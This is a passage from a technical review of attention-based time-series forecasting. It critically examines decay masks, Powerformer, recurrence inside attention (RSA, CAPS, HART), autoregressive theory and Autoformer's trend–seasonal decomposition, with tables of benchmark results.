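The logarithm is undefined at lag 0, so a working version has to shift the lags slightly. The next table shows the factor each mask applies, relative to lag 1.

| Lag in hours | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard window, 16 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LogSparse, one layer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
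| Exponential, rate 1/2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, rate 1/256 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Power law, exponent 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.006 |

For hourly demand, the same hour yesterday gets as much weight as the previous hour only if its content score is higher by 3.2 under the power law, or by 11.5 under the exponential decay with rate 1/2. Scaled scores typically differ by only 1 or 2 at the start of training, so a head with this exponential decay is very unlikely to learn the daily cycle, while a head with the power law can learn it if the content match is good.

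Even so, when content scores are equal, the power law gives lag 12 more weight than lag 24 in hourly data with a daily season, as does any score that falls steadily with distance. Over a week of such data, the last six hours get 43% of the weight and the seven daily lags together get 1.9%. The seasonal peak therefore has to come from the content scores or the rest of the model.

A practical advantage of a power law over an exponential is that it has no built-in unit of time. A lag of one day gets 1/24 of the factor for a lag of one hour, whether the data are hourly (24 steps against 1) or come every 15 minutes (96 steps against 4). An exponential decay rate chosen for hourly data has to be divided by four to treat the same delays alike in 15-minute data.

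Hegazy and colleagues also tried a mask that applies the power law to the attention score instead of the weight. They give it in the appendix of their 2026 paper as $f(k) = -k^{-\alpha}$, which has the wrong sign for a recency bias. With $\alpha = 1$, it subtracts 1 from the score at lag 1 but only 0.04 at lag 24, so if the two scores were equal before masking, lag 24 gets 2.6 times the weight of lag 1.

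The 2025 version has $-k^{\alpha}$, which does penalise distance. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the factor at lag 24 is 0.02 times the factor at lag 1. But the 2026 appendix also describes the mask as having a steep initial drop and a long, fairly flat tail, which fits $+k^{-\alpha}$ better. With $\alpha = 1$, that form would give a ratio of 0.38. The two corrections give very different masks, so it is hard to draw conclusions from the results for this mask.

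### The flip-flop memory task

The flip-flop task, which Liu and colleagues devised in 2023, tests whether a model can store one bit. The input alternates commands and digits. After "write" the model has to remember the next digit, after "ignore" it has to disregard the next digit, and after "read" it has to output the one it remembers. For the sequence write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read, the right answer is 1. A recurrent network can do this by keeping its state unchanged, but a Transformer has to find the last write among all the earlier characters.

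Hegazy and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer with four heads on strings of 512 characters, then tested it on strings unlike the training data, with many ignore commands between the last write and the last read. Accuracy was about 85% with plain attention, about 75% with ALiBi and about 100% with the power-law masks, compared with 50% for guessing.

ALiBi's result shows that a recency bias can make a model worse, probably because ALiBi's bias decays too fast. A head with exponential decay at rate 1/2 gives almost no weight to a write command 200 characters back. A power law with exponent 1 multiplies that command's weight by 1/200 of the factor used at lag 1, a reduction that a strong match on "write" can overcome. The power law also favours the latest write over older ones.

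The result of nearly 100% is well supported only for the main mask. In the paper's appendix, the second mask performs about as well as plain attention, and the paper suggests this is because the mask is flat. The task is also very different from forecasting, because the correct answer depends on a single past digit and there is no noise or cycle.

### Power-law decay in a plain Transformer

For forecasting, Hegazy and colleagues first added the main mask to the encoder and decoder self-attention of a plain Transformer with a 256-step window. They trained it with five exponents from 0.1 to 1. The table shows test MSE averaged over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. The last column uses the best exponent for each horizon.

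| Dataset | Plain attention | Exponent 1 | Best exponent per horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1.025 | 1.013 | 0.959 |
| ETTh2 | 2.321 | 2.428 | 2.148 |
| ETTm1 | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.739 |
| ETTm2 | 1.212 | 1.310 | 1.237 |
| Weather | 0.373 | 0.332 | 0.320 |
| Electricity | 0.282 | 0.284 | 0.275 |
| Traffic | 0.657 | 0.663 | 0.656 |

With the exponent fixed at 1, the mask helped on three datasets and hurt on four. With the best exponent for each horizon, it helped on six, though this comparison overstates the benefit because the exponents were chosen by test error. The Weather dataset improved most, by 11% with the fixed exponent and 14% with the best ones.

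Hegazy and colleagues conclude that the mask clearly performs best on four datasets, and that a poorly chosen decay does little harm compared with the benefit of a good one. Their ETTh2 results contradict the second claim. At a horizon of 192 steps, plain attention had an MSE of 1.889 and an exponent of 0.1 gave 1.899, but the other four exponents gave between 2.761 and 3.025, 46% to 60% worse than plain attention.

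All of these models are also poor forecasters. PatchTST's average MSE on ETTh2 is 0.331, about a seventh of the plain Transformer's.

### Powerformer

Powerformer is PatchTST with a causal mask and a decay added to its attention. Hegazy and colleagues chose PatchTST because it uses standard attention, so any difference should come from the mask and the decay. They also removed attention dropout, which randomly switches off some attention weights during training. They trained each setting three times. Both models use the better of two window lengths, 336 and 512 steps, for each dataset. The MSE values are averages over the four horizons.

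| Dataset | PatchTST | Powerformer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −3.4% |
| ETTh2 | 0.331 | 0.323 | −2.3% |
| ETTm1 | 0.352 | 0.345 | −2.0% |
| ETTm2 | 0.258 | 0.253 | −1.7% |
| Weather | 0.226 | 0.223 | −1.2% |
| Electricity | 0.159 | 0.159 | −0.3% |
| Traffic | 0.391 | 0.392 | +0.3% |

Powerformer had the best result in 46 of 56 comparisons with five other models, counting both MSE and MAE, and PatchTST was best in 9. Most of the wins are by 1% to 3%, so the count makes the lead look larger than it is. The gain on ETTh1 may also be smaller than reported. The paper's main results give an MSE of 0.361 at a horizon of 96 steps, but the lowest value in its detailed results for individual masks is 0.369. Using the detailed results would cut the average gain on ETTh1 from 3.4% to about 1.6%.

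Powerformer also beat ETSformer at every horizon on every dataset. Hegazy and colleagues take this as evidence that a decay works best when it adjusts the content scores instead of replacing them. They may be right, but Powerformer also uses patches, which ETSformer lacks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the decay.

A separate test on the ETT and Weather datasets, at horizons of 96 and 336 steps, measured the effect of each mask. Averaged over the ten cases, the MSE was 0.289 with plain attention, 0.286 with the causal mask alone and 0.283 with the decay as well, so the causal mask accounts for about half of the small gain. Adding the decay lowered the MSE in four cases, left it unchanged in five and raised it in one. The clearest gains from the decay were all on ETTm1, where the causal mask alone did worse than plain attention.

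### Tuning the decay

Hegazy and colleagues chose the mask type and rate from nine power-law settings, separately for each dataset and horizon. There was no comparable selection for PatchTST. Picking the best of nine nearly equal results tends to lower the error slightly by chance, which matters when the gains are this small.

However, the choice of exponent often hardly mattered. On Electricity with a 512-step window, moving it from 0.1 to 1 changed the MSE by at most 0.001 at any horizon. The exponent therefore needs little tuning, but this also suggests that the decay has little effect in this setting.

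The shape of the decay made little difference in forecasting either, although it made a large one in the flip-flop task. The team describes power laws as consistently better than Butterworth filters, which stay nearly flat up to a cutoff and then fall. But with a 336-step window on ETTh1, the best results for the two kinds of mask differ by 0.002 or less at every horizon. On ETTm2 at 720 steps, a Butterworth filter had the lower MSE, 0.351 against 0.358.

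Patching is one likely reason, because in hourly data it puts the same time yesterday only three tokens back. If the mask counts lags in tokens, an exponent of 1 still gives yesterday's patch a third of the factor it gives the adjacent patch. PatchTST's output layer can also use yesterday's patch directly, even if attention gives it little weight.

The weakest results were on the two most periodic datasets, Electricity and Traffic. Hegazy and colleagues attribute this to the periodicity, arguing that long windows with even weights suit strongly periodic signals better. On Traffic with a 512-step window, raising the decay exponent from 0.1 to 1 increased the MSE from 0.365 to 0.394 at 96 hours and from 0.382 to 0.407 at 192 hours. This looks like strong decay hiding the seasonal pattern, but the effect was absent at longer horizons and nearly absent with a 336-step window, so an unstable training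 run could also explain it.

When the exponent was learnable, it fell steadily during training and in some cases changed sign, which turned the decay into a preference for older steps. The researchers had to reduce its learning rate quickly to stop this. They interpret the fall as overfitting, since a weaker decay gives the model more past data to memorise, and conclude that the mask acts as a regulariser. The forecasts were about as accurate as with fixed exponents.

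They also found that a trained Powerformer had a recency bias even before the mask was applied. On Weather, the last layer's unmasked weights favoured recent steps and were close to zero for steps after the query, whereas the first layer's weights showed little preference. Hegazy and colleagues count this as strong evidence that the bias suits the data. The finding is hard to reconcile with the falling exponent, which weakened the decay while the queries and keys strengthened it. The causal mask also blocks any training signal to the scores of steps after the query, so their low values must be a side effect of how the model learned to score earlier ones.

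### Learned time penalties for irregular records

Counting lags in steps works only when measurements come at regular intervals. In intensive care, staff may record a patient's heart rate every few minutes and a blood test twice a day. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Set Transformers*, make each measurement a token with its time, value and type, and add the penalty

$$f = -\frac{|\Delta t|}{\tau},$$

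where $\Delta t$ is the actual time between two measurements. This is ALiBi's exponential decay in real time, with a learned timescale $\tau$ for each layer and head. If a head learns a $\tau$ of six hours, a reading 12 hours away keeps $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of its original factor. A second learned term raises or lowers the score for each pair of measurement types.

The tasks were to predict from 48 hours of records whether a patient would need CPR, need drugs to raise blood pressure, or die within the next 12 hours. These are classification tasks, so the results may not carry over to forecasting. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random case where the event occurred above a random one where it did not.

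| Added penalty | CPR | Death | Blood pressure drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.918 | 0.838 |
| Time | 0.753 | 0.908 | 0.836 |
| Measurement type | 0.665 | 0.918 | 0.840 |
| Both | 0.716 | 0.916 | 0.837 |

The time penalty greatly improved the prediction of CPR but slightly worsened the other two predictions. The CPR result is the least certain, because only 151 of the 326,659 test cases were positive. Recent readings may matter most for a sudden event like cardiac arrest, while the risk of death may depend more on the whole course of the illness, but Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

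*MATA-Former & SIICU* (2026), another paper on risk prediction in intensive care, uses a penalty that is zero at a time distance that depends on the query and grows on either side of it. The latest readings therefore need not get the most weight. A penalty of 5 cuts a reading's weight to 0.7% of the peak, which the paper treats as the edge of the useful range. In hourly demand, a head with such a penalty could put its peak at lag 24 instead of lag 0. It would still have only one peak, so it would give yesterday evening more weight than the evening before.

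## Recurrence: autoregressive data and recurrent updates inside attention

A decay mask makes attention favour recent steps, but the layer still processes the whole window again for every output. Recurrent models are built on the assumption that a running state contains all the past information needed for the forecast. This assumption holds exactly for autoregressive processes, so they are a useful test of what attention loses without it.

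### Autoregressive processes

In an autoregressive process of order $p$, written AR($p$), each value is a weighted sum of the previous $p$ values plus noise:

$$x_{t+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\rho_j\,x_{t-j+1} + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The coefficients $\rho_j$ are constant over time, and the noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. With one lag and $\rho = 0.9$, if a value is 2 above the average, the next is expected to be 1.8 above it. Once the last $p$ values are known, older values don't improve the forecast, so those $p$ values are the whole state. Chen and Wang contrast such finite-lag models with recurrent and state-space models, which can carry forward information from earlier dates.

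The best forecast is the sum without the noise, and its expected squared error is $\sigma^2$. A linear forecaster can learn the coefficients by ordinary least squares, which minimizes squared error on past data.

### Linear self-attention on autoregressive data

Linear forecasters often match Transformers on real data. To explain why, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, studied attention on AR($p$) series. (They are a different team from the one behind *Informer*.) They arrange the window so that each token holds $p+1$ consecutive values. With $p=2$ and five past values, the tokens are the columns of

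$$H = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & x_3 & x_4\\ x_2 & x_3 & x_4 & x_5\\ x_3 & x_4 & x_5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first three columns are solved examples, each with two values and the value that followed. The last column holds the two latest values and a zero where the forecast will go.

Their layer is linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the raw query–key scores as weights. Its forecast is

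$$\hat{x}_{n+1} = b^{\top} G_n A z, \qquad G_n = \frac{c_1c_1^{\top} + c_2c_2^{\top} + \dots + c_{n-p}c_{n-p}^{\top}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the window length, $c_i$ is the $i$-th column of $H$, $z$ holds the last $p$ values, and $A$ and $b$ contain the trained parameters. The entries of $G_n$ are averages of products of past values, taken over the solved examples.

With one lag and suitable parameters, the layer's forecast is $\alpha S_n x_n$, where $S_n$ is the average of $x_i x_{i+1}$ over the window. If the series has variance 1, $S_n$ approaches the coefficient $\rho$ as the window grows, so $\alpha = 1$ gives the best forecast, $\rho x_n$. The layer estimates the coefficient from the window and multiplies the latest value by it. Zhou and colleagues give parameters that do the same for any number of lags, so linear attention matches the best linear predictor as the window length goes to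 infinity.

In a finite window the averages fluctuate. Zhou and colleagues prove that, even with the best possible parameters, one layer has a strictly larger error than the best linear predictor:

$$\min_{A,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{x}_{n+1}-x_{n+1})^2\big] \;\ge\; \sigma^2 + \rho^{\top}\Delta_n\,\rho .$$

Here $\rho$ is the vector of coefficients, and $\Delta_n$ is a matrix that makes the last term positive whenever $\rho$ is not zero. The proof treats the layer as a linear regression on products such as $S_n x_n$, each a window average times one of the last $p$ values. $\Delta_n$ measures how much of the last $p$ values a regression on these products cannot recover. In an infinite window the averages become constants, so the products become multiples of the last $p$ values and $\Delta_n$ becomes zero.

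For Gaussian processes, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With one lag and variance 1, the gap is about $2\rho^2/n$. If $\rho = 0.9$ and the window holds 100 values, it adds 0.016 to an unavoidable error of 0.19, an increase of roughly 9%. Adding layers never raises the best achievable error and usually lowers it, but the error cannot fall below $\sigma^2$.

### How far the theorem reaches

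No model can beat the linear predictor on AR($p$) data, because a linear rule generates the series. This already rules out attention doing better, so the theorem's contribution is to show that one attention layer does strictly worse.

The comparison also favours the linear predictor because the coefficients never change, so they can be stored as trained weights. Suppose instead that half the series in a dataset have $\rho = 0.9$ and half have $\rho = -0.9$, all with variance 1. A single linear forecaster must use the same weights for both kinds. The best one gives the latest value zero weight and multiplies the value before it by 0.81, for an expected error of 0.34. The attention layer with $\alpha = 1$ estimates the coefficient from each window, and its error approaches 0.19 as the window grows. The theorem doesn't cover this case, where estimating from context should be useful.

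The theorem also leaves out parts of real Transformers, such as feed-forward layers. The last token contains the last $p$ values, so a linear map applied to that token alone would give the optimal forecast, and a feed-forward layer could learn such a map. Zhou and colleagues leave feed-forward layers to future work, although they suspect that these layers contribute much of the forecasting skill in practice.

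Omitting the softmax matters less on this kind of data. A softmax layer that the team trained under the same conditions did slightly better than linear attention but still had a larger error than least squares. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance (2026)* explains that, on an AR(1) series, linear attention layers can take steps resembling gradient descent on the squared error of $\rho$, while softmax attention can act as a kernel smoother and average the values that followed similar past values. A smoother can also follow a curved relationship, where a linear predictor is no longer optimal, so the theorem gives little information about softmax attention on nonlinear series.

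The layer loses accuracy only because it has to recover the AR($p$) coefficients from a finite sample. Missing positional information plays no part, because the order of values within each token is fixed and shuffling the solved examples leaves $G_n$ unchanged.

### The experiments and the collapse to the mean

Zhou and colleagues tested the theory only on artificial series of 50,000 values, with 70% used for training. On an AR(5) process, a one-layer model with a window of eight values followed the series closely but had a larger error than least squares. The setting was hard for attention because eight values contain only three examples of five lags followed by the next value, while least squares had 35,000 training values. Extending the window to as many as 200 values more than the number of lags reduced the gap but did not close it. Stacking up to five layers brought the error down towards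 the least-squares level, though each extra layer helped less.

They also looked at iterated forecasts, or rollouts, which they call "chain-of-thought" inference after language models that write out intermediate steps. The best rollout for an AR process repeats the recursion without noise, so it decays exponentially towards the mean while the expected error rises towards the variance of the series. For one lag with $\rho = 0.9$, variance 1 and a latest value of 2, the best forecasts are as follows.

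| Steps ahead | 1 | 3 | 10 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1.80 | 1.46 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Expected squared error | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The forecasts in the table are optimal, so this collapse is not a fault of attention, and a direct forecaster trained on the same series should learn the same forecasts. Zhou and colleagues do prove that attention's error reaches any given level no later than the linear predictor's, and usually earlier. In their 50-step rollouts, both collapsed, but linear attention collapsed first.

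The collapse can also be slow. If each hour's demand is 0.95 times its value 24 hours earlier, plus noise, the best forecast a week ahead still keeps 70% of the daily pattern.

### Exponential smoothing as attention

The exponential smoothing update from the introduction is the simplest recurrence, and it can be rewritten as attention. With smoothing factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and an initial state of zero,

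$$h_t = \beta h_{t-1} + (1-\beta)x_t = (1-\beta)\sum_{s=1}^{t}\beta^{\,t-s}x_s .$$

Now take a causal attention head that gives every step the same content score $c$ and subtracts a penalty $\lambda = -\ln\beta$ for each step of distance. Its weight on step $s$ is

$$\frac{e^{\,c-\lambda(t-s)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{t}e^{\,c-\lambda(t-r)}} = \frac{\beta^{\,t-s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{t}\beta^{\,t-r}} = \frac{(1-\beta)\beta^{\,t-s}}{1-\beta^{t}} .$$

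The weights are those of the recurrence multiplied by $1/(1-\beta^t)$, which makes them add up to one. With $\beta = 0.7$, the penalty is 0.357 per step, and the factor is 1.03 after ten steps. An ALiBi head with equal content scores is therefore an exponential smoother. ALiBi's standard rates range from 1/2, the fastest ($\beta = 0.61$), to 1/256, the slowest ($\beta = 0.996$).

The recurrence needs only the previous state to compute the next one, while the attention head recomputes all its weights at every step. *Viewing Attention as a Recurrent Neural Network* shows that attention can run as a recurrence even with unequal content scores, if the query stays the same. The state is then the running sum of the exponentiated scores and the running weighted average, and each new step updates both. This state is not enough in ordinary self-attention, where every step brings a new query that changes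 all the earlier scores.

Dropping the softmax removes the obstacle. The output of linear attention for query $q_t$ is

$$\sum_{i\le t}(q_t^{\top}k_i)\,v_i^{\top} = q_t^{\top}S_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

The matrix $S_t$ does not depend on the query and keeps the same size however long the series is. Multiplying $S_{t-1}$ by a factor below 1 at each step gives linear attention an exponential decay as well. Several models below build on this form.

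### Recurrence encoding matrices

Softmax weights can only be positive, so a softmax head with a decay can imitate smoothing but not a recurrence that oscillates. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Recurrence into Transformers*, found a way to put both kinds into attention. They start from a recurrent network without its squashing function, $h_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t$, which unrolls to

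$$h_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t-1}W_h^{\,j}\,W_x\,x_{t-j}.$$

Because of the powers of $W_h$, a computer has to process the series in order. But almost every matrix of a given rank has distinct nonzero eigenvalues, and a change of basis splits such a matrix into blocks of size one or two. The network then separates into simple recurrences, each with its own pattern of weights over the lag $j$. A real eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives the decay $\lambda^j$, and a pair of complex eigenvalues gives the damped waves $\gamma^j\cos(j\theta)$ and $\gamma^j\sin(j\theta)$.

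In hourly data, a wave with $\theta = 2\pi/24$ and $\gamma = 0.98$ has weight 0.62 at lag 24, 0.38 at lag 48 and −0.78 at lag 12. The weights are positive for the same hour on earlier days and negative for the hour half a day away, a pattern that no steadily falling penalty can produce.

Each pattern fills a recurrence encoding matrix $P$, whose entry for step $t$ and an earlier step $s$ is the weight at lag $t-s$. An attention head then mixes this matrix with its ordinary weights:

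$$\Big\{\big[1-g\big]\,\text{softmax}(QK^{\top}) + g\,P\Big\}V .$$

The gate $g$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, one per layer, while each head has its own $\lambda$ or its own $\gamma$ and $\theta$. Huang and colleagues call the result self-attention with recurrence (RSA). A recurrence matrix adds only one or two parameters to a head. It can also be dilated to skip steps, so that with a dilation of 24, only lags 24, 48, 72 and so on get weight.

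The equivalence is exact only for linear recurrences. An LSTM has nonlinear gates, and Huang and colleagues rely on the attention part to compensate for this mismatch. In a simulation that gradually shifted the data from linear to nonlinear, RSA consistently predicted better than a linear recurrent network once the nonlinear share passed 60%.

They added RSA to *Informer*, to the LogSparse Transformer of Li and colleagues, and to the language model Transformer-XL. The table gives the MSE averaged over four horizons, from 24 to 336 steps for the hourly data and from 24 to 288 for ETTm1. Weather is the hourly United States dataset from the *Informer* paper.

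| Dataset | Informer | With RSA | LogSparse | With RSA | Transformer-XL | With RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ETTh2 | 2.49 | 2.02 | 2.95 | 1.88 | 1.82 | 1.75 |
| ETTm1 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1.16 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Weather | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

RSA also replaced the original positional encodings, so the recurrence matrices alone supplied the order information. RSA helped Transformer-XL least, which already had relative positional encodings. All the models forecast ETTh2 poorly, with errors well above the value of about 1 that a constant forecast would get.

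A test of different head types on ETTh1 suggests where the gain came from. The ranges cover the mixtures of heads that Huang and colleagues tried.

| Horizon in hours | Informer | RSA without dilated heads | RSA with dilated heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.762 | 0.878–0.997 | 0.414–0.521 |
| 48 | 1.006 | 1.066–1.072 | 0.467–0.586 |
| 168 | 1.141 | 1.089–1.254 | 0.753–1.005 |
| 336 | 1.416 | 1.239–1.507 | 0.895–1.198 |

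Nearly all of RSA's improvement came from its dilated heads, which skip steps. Without them, RSA was about as accurate as Informer or worse. The tuned models set the skip to 24 hours, so the gain came from a fixed link between the same hour on successive days, which is seasonality more than recurrence from one hour to the next. RSA's main ETTh1 results are also the lowest errors from this test at each horizon, while Informer kept its published settings.

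Huang and colleagues interpret the gate as a measure of how recurrent the data are. The recurrence matrices got more than 70% of the weight in the forecasting models, compared with about 5% in a model that detects faulty code. But they recommend in their appendix starting the gate parameter at 1 for forecasting, which corresponds to 73%, and the code model started at −3, which corresponds to 5%. The gates barely moved from these starting values, so they are weak evidence of how recurrent the data are.

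Building recurrence into a model should let it learn from fewer examples, a property called sample efficiency. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Transformer-XL, with and without RSA, on smaller and smaller parts of Enwik8, a text dataset. The version with RSA led by 0.6% on the full dataset and kept its lead as the data shrank, while more weight shifted to the recurrence matrices.

RSA made a much larger difference on formal languages. In the parity task, a model must track whether a string contains an even number of ones. Like the flip-flop task, this requires a state that persists until something changes it. After training on 10,000 strings of up to 50 characters, a plain Transformer got 29% of new strings of that length right and none of those with 51 to 100 characters. The best RSA version got 99% and 67% right. None of these tests measures how much less training data a forecaster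 needs with RSA, and results on an electricity series could be different.

### CAPS

In *CAPS*, Pati, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider a series that combines a trend, a seasonal wave, and shocks that fade at a steady rate. After a power cut, for instance, the gap between demand and its normal level might shrink by the same proportion each hour, whatever happened earlier in the week. The paper proves that softmax attention can't give shocks this fixed decay. Its weights must add up to one, so a higher score for any other hour lowers the weight on the power cut.

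The proof assumes that scores depend on content. The smoothing head above has equal content scores, and in a long window its weights decay at a fixed rate regardless of the values. A Transformer could therefore use one head for decay and another for content. Pati and colleagues aim to do both in one head.

Their model is a linear attention layer with rotary encoding, which is there to align points in a cycle. It multiplies each query–key product by the sum of three factors:

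$$\underbrace{\frac{e^{p_i}\Delta_i}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{p_j}\Delta_j}}_{\text{Riemann softmax}} \;+\; \underbrace{\exp\Big(-\sum_{j=i+1}^{t}r_j\,\Delta_j\Big)}_{\text{prefix product}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_{j\le t}\Delta_j}}_{\text{clock}}$$

All the quantities come from learned functions of the tokens. The positive clock value $\Delta_i$ sets the amount of time that step $i$ counts for. The Riemann softmax weights each step by its importance $p_i$ and its clock value, much as a Riemann sum weights each height by the width of its interval. The Riemann softmax does not depend on distance and is meant for the trend. The clock factor uses only the clock values.

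The prefix product implements the recurrence. If a recurrence multiplies its state by $\beta_j$ at each step $j$, an input from step $i$ has been multiplied by $\beta_{i+1}\beta_{i+2}\cdots\beta_t$ by step $t$, and the exponential above is a product of this kind. With $r_j = 0.357$ and every clock value equal to 1, each step keeps 70% of what came before, as in the smoothing example. An hour with a clock value of 2 keeps only 49%. That hour also gets twice the weight in the clock factor, so an important hour counts for more and reduces the weight of earlier inputs faster.

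Each factor splits into a part that depends on $t$ and a part that depends on $i$, so running sums are enough to compute the output. The amount of computation then grows linearly with the length of the series instead of quadratically.

Pati and colleagues compared five versions of the layer in the same forecaster with a 96-step window. The MSE values are averages over seven datasets and four horizons.

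| Layer | MSE |
|---|---|
| Linear attention with rotary encoding | 0.314 |
| Softmax attention | 0.307 |
| Softmax attention with rotary encoding | 0.307 |
| CAPS inside a softmax | 0.309 |
| CAPS without a softmax | 0.295 |

CAPS improved on linear attention by 6% and on ordinary softmax attention by 4%. Wrapping it in a softmax gave no improvement, which Pati and colleagues attribute to the outer normalisation coupling the three factors again. On three traffic datasets with measurements every five minutes, where sudden changes matter more, CAPS improved on linear attention by between 6.5% and 27%.

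CAPS had the lowest error on four of ten datasets in a comparison with seven published forecasters. TimeMixer++, which mixes patterns at several time scales, was also best on four, and the linear model OLinear was best on two. The results for TimeMixer++ and OLinear come from their own papers. CAPS has 527,000 parameters, compared with 9.6 million for iTransformer, but CAPS needs nearly seven times as many arithmetic operations on ETTm1 at a 96-step horizon.

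The test of the separate factors gives less support to the design. Removing the Riemann softmax raised the MSE by 1.2%, and removing either the prefix product or the clock factor raised it by 1.5%, while the MAE changed by 0.3% or less. In all three cases the error rose most on Weather, by 0.009 to 0.012, compared with at most 0.003 on ETTh2. If each factor handled its own part of the series, different removals would probably hurt different datasets. Pati and colleagues also ran every experiment with a single random seed, so differences of about 1% may be due to chance.

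### Recurrent layers combined with attention

An older approach runs a recurrent network before attention and leaves attention itself unchanged. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) uses an LSTM for local patterns and attention for long-range ones. The LSTM processes past measurements along with inputs known in advance, such as upcoming holidays. Each token that reaches the attention layer then summarises the steps before it, which provides local context that a single reading lacks. Learned gates let the model skip components that are unnecessary for a given dataset, and the model outputs a set of quantiles instead of a single forecast.

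This design has the main practical drawback of recurrence. An LSTM needs 336 sequential updates to process a 336-step window, while attention computes its scores in parallel. The LSTM's updates must run in order because they are nonlinear. Linear updates can be computed in parallel because their multipliers can be combined in any grouping. The pretrained forecaster in *FlowState (2025)* uses a state-space model, and the paper names linear state updates as a main advantage over LSTMs.

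Stability limits how long a recurrence can retain past values. A multiplier of 1.05 per step makes a value grow 108-fold over 96 steps, so Huang and colleagues force $\lambda$ between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ below 1. A multiplier of 0.9 is stable but leaves only 8% of a value after a day of hourly data. Keeping half the weight on the same hour last week requires a multiplier of about 0.996. The running product in CAPS also has a numerical limit, because the layer divides by the product up to step $i$. With $r_j = 0.357$ and clock values of 1, the reciprocal of that product exceeds the range of 32-bit arithmetic after about 250 steps, and the longest sequences in the experiments have 816. The layer therefore needs slower decay or some safeguard in the code.

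Fading memory causes a problem in direct forecasting. In *HART* (October 2026), Lin, Xu and colleagues studied RWKV-7, a recurrent language model whose state is a matrix like $S_t$ above. Their version reads the past in patches and then processes placeholder patches for the whole horizon, so the state keeps changing although no new measurements arrive. If each placeholder step kept 95% of the state and added nothing useful, less than 4% would remain after a horizon of 64 patches. On an artificial signal, the model's forecast lost its amplitude over the horizon, while the forecast of a Transformer trained in the same way did not.

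Lin and colleagues measured the size of what each layer writes into the state. In the first eleven of twelve layers, these writes were 3% to 40% smaller over the placeholders than over the past, while the matrices that carry the old state forward hardly changed in size. In the last layer, the writes were 34% larger. This fits their explanation but, as they acknowledge, doesn't prove it, because the size of a matrix doesn't show how much history survives in it.

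They address this by alternating attention blocks with RWKV blocks, so that a placeholder can look up past patches directly before the recurrent update. They compared the resulting model, HART, with recurrent models of similar size, including TiRex, a forecaster built on xLSTM, an extended LSTM. These are the long-horizon results on two benchmarks, measured in MASE, the mean absolute error relative to a forecast that copies the last season. Lower is better.

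| Model | GIFT-Eval | TIME |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV only | 0.770 | 0.755 |
| TiRex | 0.767 | 0.761 |
| HART | 0.752 | 0.723 |

HART was about as good as the purely recurrent models at short horizons and better overall than a pure Transformer of similar size.

Purely recurrent forecasters remain competitive despite the fading. *On Subquadratic Architectures (2026)* compared models whose compute grows more slowly than the square of the sequence length, all pretrained on many series and tested on new ones. With 10 million parameters, an xLSTM had a MASE of 0.733 on GIFT-Eval, compared with 0.767 for the next best model. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer (2026)* found that a plain patch Transformer performed about as well as recent specialised forecasters of similar size. TiRex and *FlowState* reached competitive accuracy with fewer parameters, as a well-chosen inductive bias should allow, but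 nobody had yet shown that their advantage lasts in much larger models.

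## Trend, seasonality and period matching

The recurrence matrices of Huang and colleagues helped mainly by linking each hour to the same hour on earlier days. *Autoformer* (2021) built a forecaster around that link. The model separates the trend of a series from its seasonal part, and it replaces self-attention with a search for the lags at which the series resembles itself.

### The decomposition block

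Autoformer splits a series with a moving average:

$$X_{\text{trend}} = \text{AvgPool}(\text{Padding}(X)), \qquad X_{\text{season}} = X - X_{\text{trend}}.$$

AvgPool replaces each value with the average of the values around it, usually 25 of them. Padding repeats the first and last values of the window so that the output is as long as the input. The average is the trend, and the remainder is the seasonal part. According to *Dualformer* (2026), the linear forecaster DLinear reuses this split and applies a single-layer linear network to each part.

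A 25-step moving average of hourly data covers a day and one hour, so the peaks and troughs of the daily cycle almost cancel. At other sampling rates they may not. For a sine wave with a period of $p$ steps, the average keeps a share $\sin(25\pi/p)\,/\,(25\sin(\pi/p))$ of the wave, and that share goes into the trend.

| Cycle | Period in steps | Share of the wave in the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, hourly data | 24 | −4% |
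| Daily, 15-minute data (ETTm) | 96 | 89% |
| Daily, 10-minute data (Weather) | 144 | 95% |
| Weekly, hourly data | 168 | 96% |

With a 25-step average, most of a smooth daily cycle in ETTm or Weather counts as trend, and so does the weekly cycle in Electricity and Traffic.

Moving averages also blur abrupt changes. Suppose a factory opens and demand jumps from 100 to 150 within an hour. One hour before the jump, the average includes 12 of the new values and is 124, so the seasonal part is −24. An hour later the average is 126 and the seasonal part is +24. The seasonal part therefore swings by 48 because of a change that happened only once.

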